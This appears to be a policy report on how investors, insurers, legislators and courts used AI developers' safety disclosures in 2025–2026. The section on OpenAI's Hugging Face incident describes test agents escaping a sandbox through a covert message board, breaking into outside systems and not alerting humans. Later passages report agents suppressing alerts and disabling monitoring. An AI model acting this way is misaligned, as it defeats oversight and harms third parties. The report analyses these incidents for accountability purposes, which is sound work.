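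The price of Anthropic's shares is not evidence that investors ignored safety. Anthropic had talked about catastrophic risk for years, so most buyers had presumably allowed for it already, and the price might have been higher without the incidents. A fair test would compare the shares' movement with the market's in the day or two after an unexpected finding. Researchers could not do this for the cards that Anthropic published up to 9 November, because the shares were not yet trading. Alphabet and Meta have been listed for years, but their other businesses are so large that a finding about one model would hardly affect their share prices.

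Investors did react to other news. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate of Anthropic's value on prediction markets fell by about 4% after a disappointing third-quarter revenue figure. When AI shares fell sharply on 5 November, Reuters cited worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

OpenAI has no public prospectus. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June, when it was worth $852 billion (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). In September, Sam Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 and said the company had a lot to do on safety and alignment first (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). If that was the main reason, safety work has delayed one of the largest share sales ever planned. But safety is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to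 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported in June, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, that Altman was considering a delay to get a higher valuation.

### How an insurer gets from evidence to a price

An underwriter, the person who decides whether to insure a customer and at what price, estimates how often a loss will happen and how much it will cost. A company with a 1% chance each year of losing $5 million has an expected loss of $50,000 a year. To that amount, the insurer adds its expenses and a return for the investors whose money is at risk. It also caps what it will pay, makes the customer bear the first part of any loss, and excludes some causes.

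Car insurers can estimate the frequency and cost of claims from millions of past accidents, but there are few past claims for AI agents. Test results are a limited substitute because losses also depend on how a firm uses its agent. If a system card shows that 1% of attempts to hijack an agent succeed, a firm whose agent reads ten hostile emails a year would expect about one successful attack a decade, while a firm whose agent reads 10,000 would expect about two a week. The cost of an attack also depends on whether the agent can only draft replies or can also make payments. An underwriter would learn more about an agent's exposure to attacks and its permissions from the firm than from the developer's card.

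A safety framework is even less useful for pricing an ordinary business insurance policy, because it mostly concerns disasters, such as a biological attack, that would be far too large for the policy to cover.

### When every customer has the same accident

Insurance works best when accidents are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% annual chance of a $1 million loss. The insurer should expect about ten claims a year, costing $10 million. If the losses are independent, the chance of more than 20 claims in a year is below 1 in 500, so the insurer can operate quite safely with $20 million available.

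Now suppose that all 1,000 firms use the same AI model, and there is a 1% chance each year that the model fails for all of them. The average cost is still $10 million a year. But in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the remaining year it owes $1 billion.

The insurer now has to keep $1 billion available. If its investors want 8% a year for putting their money at risk, each firm would have to pay about $83,000, compared with about $10,700 when the losses were independent (both figures leave out expenses). The price is nearly eight times as high even though no firm is more likely to have an accident. Many firms would refuse to pay it, and many insurers would rather not offer the policy.

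AllMind AI, a financial news service, similarly describes the industry's concern as being that insurers could absorb a single large loss, which the broker Aon put at $400 million, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from one failure of an AI agent.

An insurer could reduce the danger by spreading its customers across models. With 200 customers on each of five models that fail independently, one failure would produce 200 claims instead of 1,000. But models from different developers probably don't fail independently. In Anthropic's blackmail test, for example, several rivals' models behaved much as Claude did. A new way of hijacking agents might also work on several models at once.

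### Exclusions and specialist cover

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for injury, damage or defamation. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, drafted these exclusions, and insurers have also written their own. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an April report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude damage related to AI. CSIS calls this "regulating by withdrawal" and argues that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively forbidden.

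That seems too strong so far, because permission to exclude AI does not show how many policies do so. Futurism reported that AIG, a large insurer, asked for exclusions but said it had "no plans to implement them at this time". The largest developers also still operate with far less insurance than they want.

An insurer that excludes all generative AI from its coverage has no reason to find out which model a customer uses, so a developer that tests carefully and publishes the results gets no more credit from that insurer than one that publishes nothing.

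Specialist insurers have more reason to look closely. Testudo, a startup with backing from the Lloyd's of London insurance market, insures against AI risks and helps customers find and reduce their weak points, according to Ross (2026). The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018 and examines each system before covering it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, combines insurance for AI agents with independent audits against its own standard.

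These insurers rely on private evidence about the product they are insuring. No insurer appears to have said publicly that it uses a developer's safety framework or system card to set prices or conditions. Some underwriters may consult system cards without saying so, but the published information has not satisfied everyone in the trade. Dennis Bertram, head of European cyber insurance at the specialist insurer Mosaic, said of AI, "it's too much of a black box", according to Futurism.

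### The developers' own insurance

AI developers have trouble insuring themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside some of its investors' money instead. OpenAI had raised about $60 billion by then, about 200 times the coverage.

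Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had to pay part of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement itself because its insurance did not cover the full amount, and that it had promised to cover some legal costs for others without any upper limit (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). It also disclosed that insurance for its directors and officers was becoming more expensive. This cover usually costs more when a company goes public, because shareholders may sue, so the rise need not reflect any judgement about safety.

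Anthropic warned in the same filing that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could pay for a catastrophic accident. The head of cyber insurance at Liberty called the warning "a signal" (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*). Underwriters are used to reading prospectuses, which may be why the warning got their attention more easily than hundreds of pages of test results.

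A developer that insures itself loses a possible outside reader of its risk report, and has to persuade at most its own board that the risks are acceptable. An insurer with money at stake could ask to see the unredacted report and refuse to cover a model if the report did not satisfy it.

### Could insurers oversee developers?

Some researchers think insurers could do much of what regulators now do badly. Insurers could hire experts, inspect a developer confidentially, charge careful companies less and require better safeguards as a condition of cover. Unlike an attorney general, an insurer would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law.

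LawAI, a research institute, argues that insurance can make companies more careful if they would otherwise have too little reason to take care, although insured companies may also become less careful because someone else will pay. It compares AI with fire. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but gets no reward for that, so homeowners spend too little. An insurer that covers most of the street saves money on every house that doesn't burn, so it has good reason to push for fireproofing.

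The comparison fits the 1,000 firms that share a model. Each firm is too small to influence the developer, but their insurer would save $5 million a year on average if the chance of failure fell from 1% to 0.5%. The insurer has no contract with the developer, but it could charge firms less if they used a model that had passed an independent test, such as FAR.AI's minimum standard for resisting jailbreaks. This would give developers a commercial reason to pass the test.

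Insurers have much less power over the developers themselves. If OpenAI's $300 million of cover cost 5% of the limit, OpenAI would pay $15 million a year, and doubling that would hardly matter to a company worth hundreds of billions. Insurers also have a limited incentive to inspect developers. An inspection that cut the chance of a full payout from 2% to 1% would save the insurer $3 million on average, so it would not spend more than that. The expected benefit to the public could be thousands of times larger, but the insurer would not receive any of it.

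The idea's biggest weakness is catastrophes. An insurer that excludes them, or caps its payment at $300 million, loses no more from a catastrophe that kills a million people than from one expensive data breach, so it would concentrate on data breaches, as customers do. A law could require developers to carry several billion dollars of cover for catastrophic harm, which would give insurers more leverage and more reason to inspect. But Anthropic's warning about the insurance industry's capacity suggests that much of this cover might not be available at a reasonable price.

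Insurers have dealt with a lack of data before. Semafor reports that they lost heavily on cyberattacks in the 2010s because they had little history to go on. They adapted by raising prices, narrowing their cover and building better models of the risk. They could do this because cyberattacks were frequent and the industry survived its mistakes. Insurers can't learn to price AI catastrophes the same way, because several would have to happen first.

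Near misses, such as an agent that escaped its test environment without doing much damage, would be a better source. California's anonymised yearly summaries won't help an insurer price cover for a particular company. The insurer would have to ask the developer for its records, and a developer rich enough to insure itself can refuse.

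## Legislators

Refusing a legislature's questions is riskier for a developer than refusing an insurer's, because legislators can change the law. Legislators have used safety documents to question companies, to support arguments in debate and as templates for new statutes. The documents have had the most effect as templates, mainly because companies were already publishing them and less because of what they reported about particular models.

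### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free for anyone to use and published nothing about its safety tests. On 3 April the head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that the model had no model card because it was an "experimental" release. TIME later pointed out that Google had by then rolled it out to all its free users.

*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) compared the release with Google's promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google pledged to publish a report with every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art. It made similar commitments under a G7 code of conduct that October and at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Google told the reporters that a model card was "forthcoming", but did not answer when asked whether British or American government testers had examined the model.

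Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that the card was six pages long and that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology called it "meager". Bankston suspected that Google had not finished its testing. Google said any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". On 28 April it added a 17-page document with detailed results. This document mentioned outside testers but did not name them. Later technical reports, published by June, did not name them either, according to PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

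PauseAI UK, the British branch of the activist group PauseAI, then organised the *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive and published on 29 August. TIME and Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025) both reported 60 signatories, but the published letter lists 63. Only 14 were members of the House of Commons, while 22 sat in the House of Lords and 27 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

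The signatories accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They asked it to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for future safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and the dates of their tests.

Google replied through the press that it was fulfilling its commitments. It told TIME that it had shared the model with Apollo Research, two other firms and the British government's AI Security Institute, and that the institute had received it only after the release. Google had not disclosed these facts for five months, until the letter or TIME's questions about it prompted it to. The late access is awkward for Google because companies at Seoul had promised to assess models before deploying them and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate".

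Neither news story reports that Google accepted any of the three requests. When Google upgraded Deep Think in February 2026, the only published safety evaluations were again of an older model.

The card had been out for four months before the letter, so the letter cannot have caused its publication. Press criticism may have hastened it, though by 2 April, before either news outlet published its story, Google had already promised a card. Parliamentarians needed no technical knowledge to notice that a document was missing. PauseAI supplied the argument, and its volunteers emailed MPs to ask for signatures. Its background paper relied on journalists for Google's statements.

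### Letters from Congress

In December 2025 two Democratic and two Republican senators wrote to eight AI companies about their safety disclosures. They described system cards as "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models" (Office of Senator Britt, *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies*, 2025). In the full letter (Office of Senator Schatz, *Schatz, Britt, Colleagues Press AI Companies*), they complained that cards can appear after the product, lack a standard format and go out of date while the model is still in use. They also objected that developers decide for themselves which releases count as major.

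Researchers had made similar complaints, but the senators did not cite a finding from any card. They were mainly worried about chatbots that had encouraged children to harm themselves, and they asked the companies for 11 commitments in their letter. When NBC News sought comment for *Senators ask AI companies to commit to safety disclosures, citing teen suicides*, Anthropic and Meta pointed to their transparency websites, Microsoft declined to comment, and Character.AI said it was reviewing the letter.

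Later letters were more specific. On 10 August 2026, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 28 colleagues sent OpenAI 23 questions about the attack on Hugging Face (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They asked how and when OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, and whether the required safeguards had been in place.

They also returned to the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute of February and asked what OpenAI was doing to comply with its framework now that its models clearly had long-range autonomy.

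The footnotes cite company announcements, Politico and Axios, but no system card or framework, and the question about February has no source. That question closely follows the Midas Project's complaint and the press coverage of it, although someone on a member's staff may also have read the card. If the question started with the complaint, it reached Congress six months later, and only after a serious incident.

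OpenAI answered on 31 August. According to Casar (2026), it referred him to a conference talk, a blog post and outside investigations, but did not release the logs or say how it had classified the models. OpenAI also said its engineers were building a way to shut systems down automatically, which it had already described in public (The Next Web, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, 2026). Anthropic had received a similar letter, and Casar called its reply insufficient too (Office of Rep. Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). He gave both companies until 15 September, but as a member of the minority party he cannot compel them to answer.

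In his letter of 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted OpenAI's admission that its model Astra was "less monitorable". He asked why OpenAI had released the model only weeks after the company's agents had evaded safeguards and hacked other firms. OpenAI had published the finding in Astra's card six days earlier, but the letter cites a post on X by Korbak, an OpenAI researcher, who apparently brought it to the senator's attention. Blumenthal also used the finding to argue for mandatory independent audits under a bill he had introduced with Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

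The next day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Hawley had opened an investigation through the Senate subcommittee he chairs. He was responding to OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack and complained that the company had "redacted many important details". He demanded answers to 16 questions by 1 October, along with a wide range of documents. As a chairman in the majority party, he is better placed than Casar to force a company to respond.

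Examples of members quoting a system card in a hearing or floor speech are harder to find. In August, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked the Speaker of the House to schedule open hearings at which the chief executives of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. They cited the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced but did not cite any safety framework or system card.

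Anthropic made the clearest change in conduct by a company after a legislator's letter. It had given selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws, under agreements that restricted what they could tell others. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to object, and Anthropic then allowed participants to share information about urgent threats with trusted partners, according to his office's *RELEASE*. His office has an interest in claiming credit, but his request was specific and the change matched it.

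Gottheimer had less success with a question about Anthropic's safety policy. In April he asked why the company had weakened some of its safeguards and also raised a leak of its source code. The company's statement in Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026) addresses only the leak.

### How company policies became law

California's disclosure law grew out of a failed attempt at stronger regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would publish more about their models and outsiders would have ways to check the claims.

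SB 53 was meant to carry out those recommendations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The bill's sponsors included Encode, then called Encode Justice, and Anthropic supported it. The leading developers had already written safety plans, so legislators could require every large developer to have one and follow it.

The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act argued that many major companies had promised to create safety plans but no law required them to (New York State Senate). Assembly member Alex Bores, who championed the bill, answered industry opponents by saying that "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law" (TechRepublic, *RAISE Act*).

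Bores added in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* that companies had failed to meet their voluntary commitments as they raced to release models. The commitments were therefore evidence that the duties were practicable, and companies' failure to meet them was evidence that a law was needed. Google's late card supports the second argument, though the available texts do not show that it changed any vote.

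California's legislators weakened the bill to meet opponents' concerns. Among other changes, they:

- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million;
- made assessments of risks from in-house use confidential, where an earlier version would have published them.

Outsiders thus have difficulty learning about internal models partly because of political bargaining, and not simply because of an oversight by people who copied the companies' documents too closely.

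### Why Illinois added audits

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices. The legislature passed SB 315 with support from both parties, according to *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (June 2026), a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker. The governor signed the bill in July, and the yearly audits begin in 2028. Faegre Drinker says the audits are meant to check whether companies keep their own safety commitments "rather than relying on self-reporting".

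This does reflect doubt that publication is enough, but the doubt did not begin in Illinois. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that legislators in both Illinois and New York were considering yearly outside audits. California dropped the audits from its bill to satisfy opponents, and New York's final law has none. New York created its new office instead. Fees on developers will fund it, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The differences among the three laws therefore probably reflect what their supporters could get passed more than how far those supporters trusted companies' reports.

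Even an auditor with full access could not have fully settled the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, because someone would still have had to decide what the disputed clause in OpenAI's framework meant.

### Governments and Mythos Preview

When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April 2026, largely because of its hacking ability, politicians and officials paid attention. Hawley told Raw Story, "It's here," and called for legislation (*Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, 2026). Anyone could understand Anthropic's decision without reading the model's 244-page card. Gottheimer had asked about Mythos and cyberattacks before Anthropic published the card.

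On 21 May New York's Department of Financial Services warned the firms it regulates that certain frontier models could find and exploit security flaws with unprecedented speed and scale, and urged them to strengthen their defences before such models became widely available. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. The order also called for a classified process to decide which models need special attention, and a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to models before release.

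The timing and subject of both measures suggest that Mythos influenced them, but Faegre Drinker does not say whether officials relied on the card, their own testing or private briefings. The executive order at least shows that the administration wanted information it could not get from a published card, and officials who can test a model before release have less need to wait for the developer's account of it.

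The most forceful action relied on nonpublic information. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to the models for all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) says the department cited an undisclosed national security concern, which later turned out to involve a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The letter raised concerns about the government's lack of transparency. Outsiders could not use Anthropic's card for the two models to judge the government's order, because the government had not disclosed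 its evidence.

### Disclosures or incidents

The Hugging Face attack cannot have prompted the new state legislation, because OpenAI did not reveal its part in the attack until 21 July 2026. California had enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York had completed the RAISE Act in March 2026, and the Illinois legislature had passed its audit bill by mid-June. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill for a federal testing programme also came before the disclosure, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). It had not become law when Blumenthal cited it a year later.

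There is strong evidence that disclosure shaped the form of the laws, but only weak evidence that any particular finding in a system card persuaded legislators to act. California tried to regulate frontier models in 2024, before most of the cards discussed here existed, and its legislators were responding largely to expert warnings about future harm. Developers' existing safety frameworks gave them a practice they could require.

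Incidents have had a more obvious effect on congressional scrutiny. Ten days after OpenAI's admission, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published a letter requesting a briefing, and the letters from Casar, Blumenthal and Hawley followed within six weeks. The attack also made OpenAI more willing to accept regulation, at least in public. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that in August it asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and to add stronger security rules. These changes would address a risk that arises before release, when a model's card has not yet been published. They could also help OpenAI, because smaller rivals would struggle to meet the costs.

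Legislators often depend on companies to tell them about incidents. Congress might not have heard of Anthropic's three break-ins if the company had not disclosed them. But Hugging Face announced its break-in five days before OpenAI took responsibility, so Congress would have learned of that attack even if OpenAI had said nothing, though perhaps not whose models had carried it out.

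## Attorneys general, regulators and courts

OpenAI did not answer Representative Casar's main questions about the Hugging Face attack, and he could do little except ask again. An attorney general can subpoena documents and sue. Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, did both in the autumn of 2026. His case is the best test so far of what an enforcer can do with a developer's published safety statements.

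### How a published statement becomes evidence

Suppose a developer writes that its staff watch its test agents at all hours, and its logs show that nobody was watching for a whole weekend. That gap between statement and conduct could support several legal claims:

- **Deception.** Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the state has to show that the statement was likely to mislead the public. It does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.
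- **Breach of a framework.** If the sentence is in a large developer's safety framework, the Attorney General can seek a penalty under SB 53 even if no customer ever read it. SB 53 also bars materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its framework, unless they were reasonable and in good faith.
- **Negligence.** Someone harmed by an agent could argue that the company took on the job of watching it and did so carelessly. Lawyers call this negligent undertaking. It is one of the seven claims in Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a private suit filed in San Francisco.

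All of these claims are easier to prove when the statement is specific.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an internal research model. OpenAI had left off the filters meant to stop its public models from attempting dangerous hacking. The agents were supposed to have no internet access beyond an internal copy of Artifactory, a tool for storing software.

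Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives a timeline from a private lawsuit, which drew largely on reports that OpenAI and METR published on 26 August:

- By 26 May, agents had turned Artifactory into a covert message board and used a flaw in it to reach the internet.
- On 26 June, they took administrator control of it.
- On 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised copy offline. It resumed the tests two days later, and the agents soon built a new message board.
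- On 10 and 11 July, agents used leaked credentials to get into Hugging Face and uploaded a malicious dataset that made its servers reveal more. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one small part of the system to controlling several clusters of machines.

METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that their conduct was unethical and outside their task, but they did not try to alert a human. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

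Readers of system cards could not have predicted this, because the research model was unreleased and so had no card. SB 53 did not require one.

### California's complaint

On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta filed *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public by repeatedly saying that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to hold them. He also alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped.

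The timeline supports the last allegation. OpenAI knew enough on 5 July to take the compromised tool offline, yet it restarted the tests two days later. It may have believed it had fixed the problem. The claim of deception is harder to assess because it depends on what OpenAI promised about its test environments and when.

The complaint's first page lists two legal grounds, the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. Public nuisance covers conduct that endangers a whole community, whether or not the company promised anything. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices. Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he also wants the company to give up any profits from those practices. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) adds that he is seeking penalties of $2,500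 per violation from each defendant found responsible.

The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which equals the maximum penalty for 400 violations of the older law. But California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person misled. If a court did that for a million misled users, the penalty under the older law could reach $2.5 billion.

The complaint's first page does not mention SB 53, although the law had been in force for six months when the attack happened. SB 53 could still matter to the case, because a claim under the Unfair Competition Law can be based on a violation of another statute. The complaint's opening pages do not mention the Preparedness Framework or any system card, and Newsday and Smalley describe only the two older grounds.

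Bonta has good reasons to prefer the older laws. To win under SB 53, he might have to establish what OpenAI's framework requires when the company uses a model internally, the subject of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. The Unfair Competition Law applies to anything OpenAI told the public, including blog posts, and lawyers have decades of rulings to guide them.

OpenAI's later disclosures do appear in the complaint. According to Newsday, Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites OpenAI research published a month later that found more capable models are harder to supervise.

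OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic has disclosed break-ins by its own models, but that doesn't rebut the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own testing. OpenAI also said it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It announced these improvements before the suit, so the suit cannot have caused them, though the state's investigation may have contributed.

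### Nineteen cases and eighty losses of control

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, October). A month later, Bonta wrote in the complaint that OpenAI had admitted to his office losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing".

The two counts may not measure the same thing, so the difference between them does not establish that OpenAI hid more than 60 incidents. The complaint's opening pages do not define a loss of control, and Bonta's press statement more loosely called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

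The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident or two, depending on the definition, because the agents got out before 5 July and again after 7 July. An agent that switches off its monitoring during ordinary office work has misbehaved, but not "during testing". OpenAI may also have found more cases between mid-October and mid-November.

Under SB 53's narrower definition, developers must report a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could therefore have lost control of agents dozens of times without having to report most of those cases under SB 53.

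*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, besides the total, the complaint lists earlier cases at RubyGems, a software repository, and at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. In another case, agents got administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys. OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems, and some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. Several of these incidents were already public.

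Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The subpoena had produced little seven weeks later, when he complained that OpenAI had sent his office public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. Now that Bonta has sued, he can question OpenAI's staff under oath and ask a judge to order the company to hand over documents.

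### Other cases against OpenAI

Other plaintiffs have also relied on what OpenAI published, but seldom on its main safety documents.

| Plaintiff | Main legal grounds | Published material used |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, June 2026 | Deceptive trade practices; public nuisance | Safety web page, social media posts, advertisements |
| LASST, a legal nonprofit, September 2026 | Unfair competition, based on a computer crime law | OpenAI's technical report and a blog post; METR's report |
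| Tamlyn Hunt, a Hawaii resident, 2025 | Product liability; negligence; public nuisance | A pledge on safety research; an essay on planning for advanced AI |

Florida is suing OpenAI mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users, including children. In *Office of the Attorney General, State of Florida vs. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), the state quotes OpenAI's claim that safety is "core to our mission" and reproduces posts that present ChatGPT as suitable for teenagers. It also objects to advertisements that did not mention that ChatGPT can be wrong.

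One of Florida's allegations concerns the testing that a system card is supposed to describe. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports that, according to the state, OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o for only one week and Altman overruled safety staff who wanted longer. The team responsible for catastrophic risks later allegedly admitted the process had been "squeezed". Someone reading a system card that lists only the tests and their results would not learn that staff had asked for more time.

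In September, Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight while the case continues. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was harming children and giving adults dangerous medical advice. OpenAI said it had built protections for children and would keep improving the model.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued over the Hugging Face attack seven weeks before California did. LASST argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Its complaint relies on a California law, in force since January, that bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

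OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST may have trouble showing it has the right to sue, because the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST. It argues that its staff had to spend dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public because of the attack. Even so, the case shows how useful a detailed incident report can be to a plaintiff, since LASST could describe the attack almost day by day without obtaining any internal documents.

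Hunt tried something closer to enforcing a safety framework. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he explained that he wanted a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company adopted safety measures it had endorsed. One was its abandoned pledge to spend 20% of its computing resources on safety research. Hunt also objected that OpenAI had dropped guardrails against disinformation in April 2025, apparently referring to its revised Preparedness Framework, though he cited a Fortune story about it. OpenAI argued that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president.

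No prominent private suit appears to be based on a quotation from a system card or the Preparedness Framework. There may be some less prominent ones, since complaints about chatbots often run to dozens of pages and quote many company statements.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a national ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, is also investigating. It has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and CBS News reported that it wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, it then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The commission has not published what it received, so outsiders cannot tell whether its staff are comparing the companies' conduct with their frameworks.

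### Supervision from Brussels

The European AI Office should have less need for subpoenas, because companies that signed the Code of Practice must send it their unredacted frameworks and full model reports. Its staff can compare a new framework with the previous one before anyone is hurt. They can also ask for more information, and the Commission can fine a company that ignores a formal request or gives a misleading answer.

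Little is publicly known about what the office has done with these documents. It sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. It does not appear to have announced a fine, or a finding that any company broke its framework. That may be reasonable for a small unit in its first months, and officials may have obtained changes in private. But outsiders cannot tell whether the office is supervising companies carefully or leaving their reports unread.

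The attack on Hugging Face came about three weeks too early to test the new powers. The next serious incident will be a better test, because by then the office should have the company's promises and a report of what went wrong. The office could help outsiders judge its work by publishing how many frameworks it has reviewed, how many questions it has asked and how often a company has changed something in response.

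### What prompts enforcers to act

Supporters of disclosure can cite California's deception claim against OpenAI. Bonta could not accuse the company of misleading the public about its sandboxes if it had never described them. An enforcer can also hold a company to its published promise without having to establish what a careful developer would do.

The timing suggests that governments act after reported harm rather than on disclosures alone. In February, the Midas Project gave California an allegation, based on two public documents, that OpenAI had broken its own framework. No public enforcement followed. After the July attack, the state opened an investigation, served a subpoena and sued within about four months. Florida and the eight other states also acted over alleged injuries to users, and British Columbia sued after a mass shooting.

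The February allegation is only one case, and Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The office may have looked into it and found OpenAI's reading of the clause defensible. Still, prosecutors have limited staff, and a judge is more likely to grant an order against a company whose agents have hacked someone than against one that skipped a safeguard with no visible result.

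California could also have sued without any safety disclosure. The nuisance claim concerns the danger OpenAI created, and LASST's claim concerns unauthorised access to computers. Disclosure made the cases easier to bring, and the most useful documents were the reports OpenAI and METR published after the attack. As far as the public record shows, system cards and frameworks contributed much less.

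Waiting for harm before enforcing is a serious weakness in laws meant to prevent catastrophes. Enforcement after a break-in at a software company can still do some good, because the company can recover and the court can order better safeguards, but enforcement after an engineered pandemic would come far too late. If attorneys general want frameworks to prevent such disasters, they will have to bring some cases over broken promises that have not yet hurt anyone.

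### Whether liability makes promises vaguer

A company that can lose a lawsuit over a precise promise has a reason to write a vague one. Company lawyers would draw this lesson from the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. OpenAI defended itself partly by citing the system card, telling Fortune that the card showed the model had completed its "full testing and governance process".

Companies were already loosening their commitments before California sued. xAI, for example, loosened its limit on dishonesty. But some of the revisions Zhu studied came before SB 53 took effect, and competition could explain them just as well as liability. Nobody has yet shown that fear of lawsuits caused a particular change.

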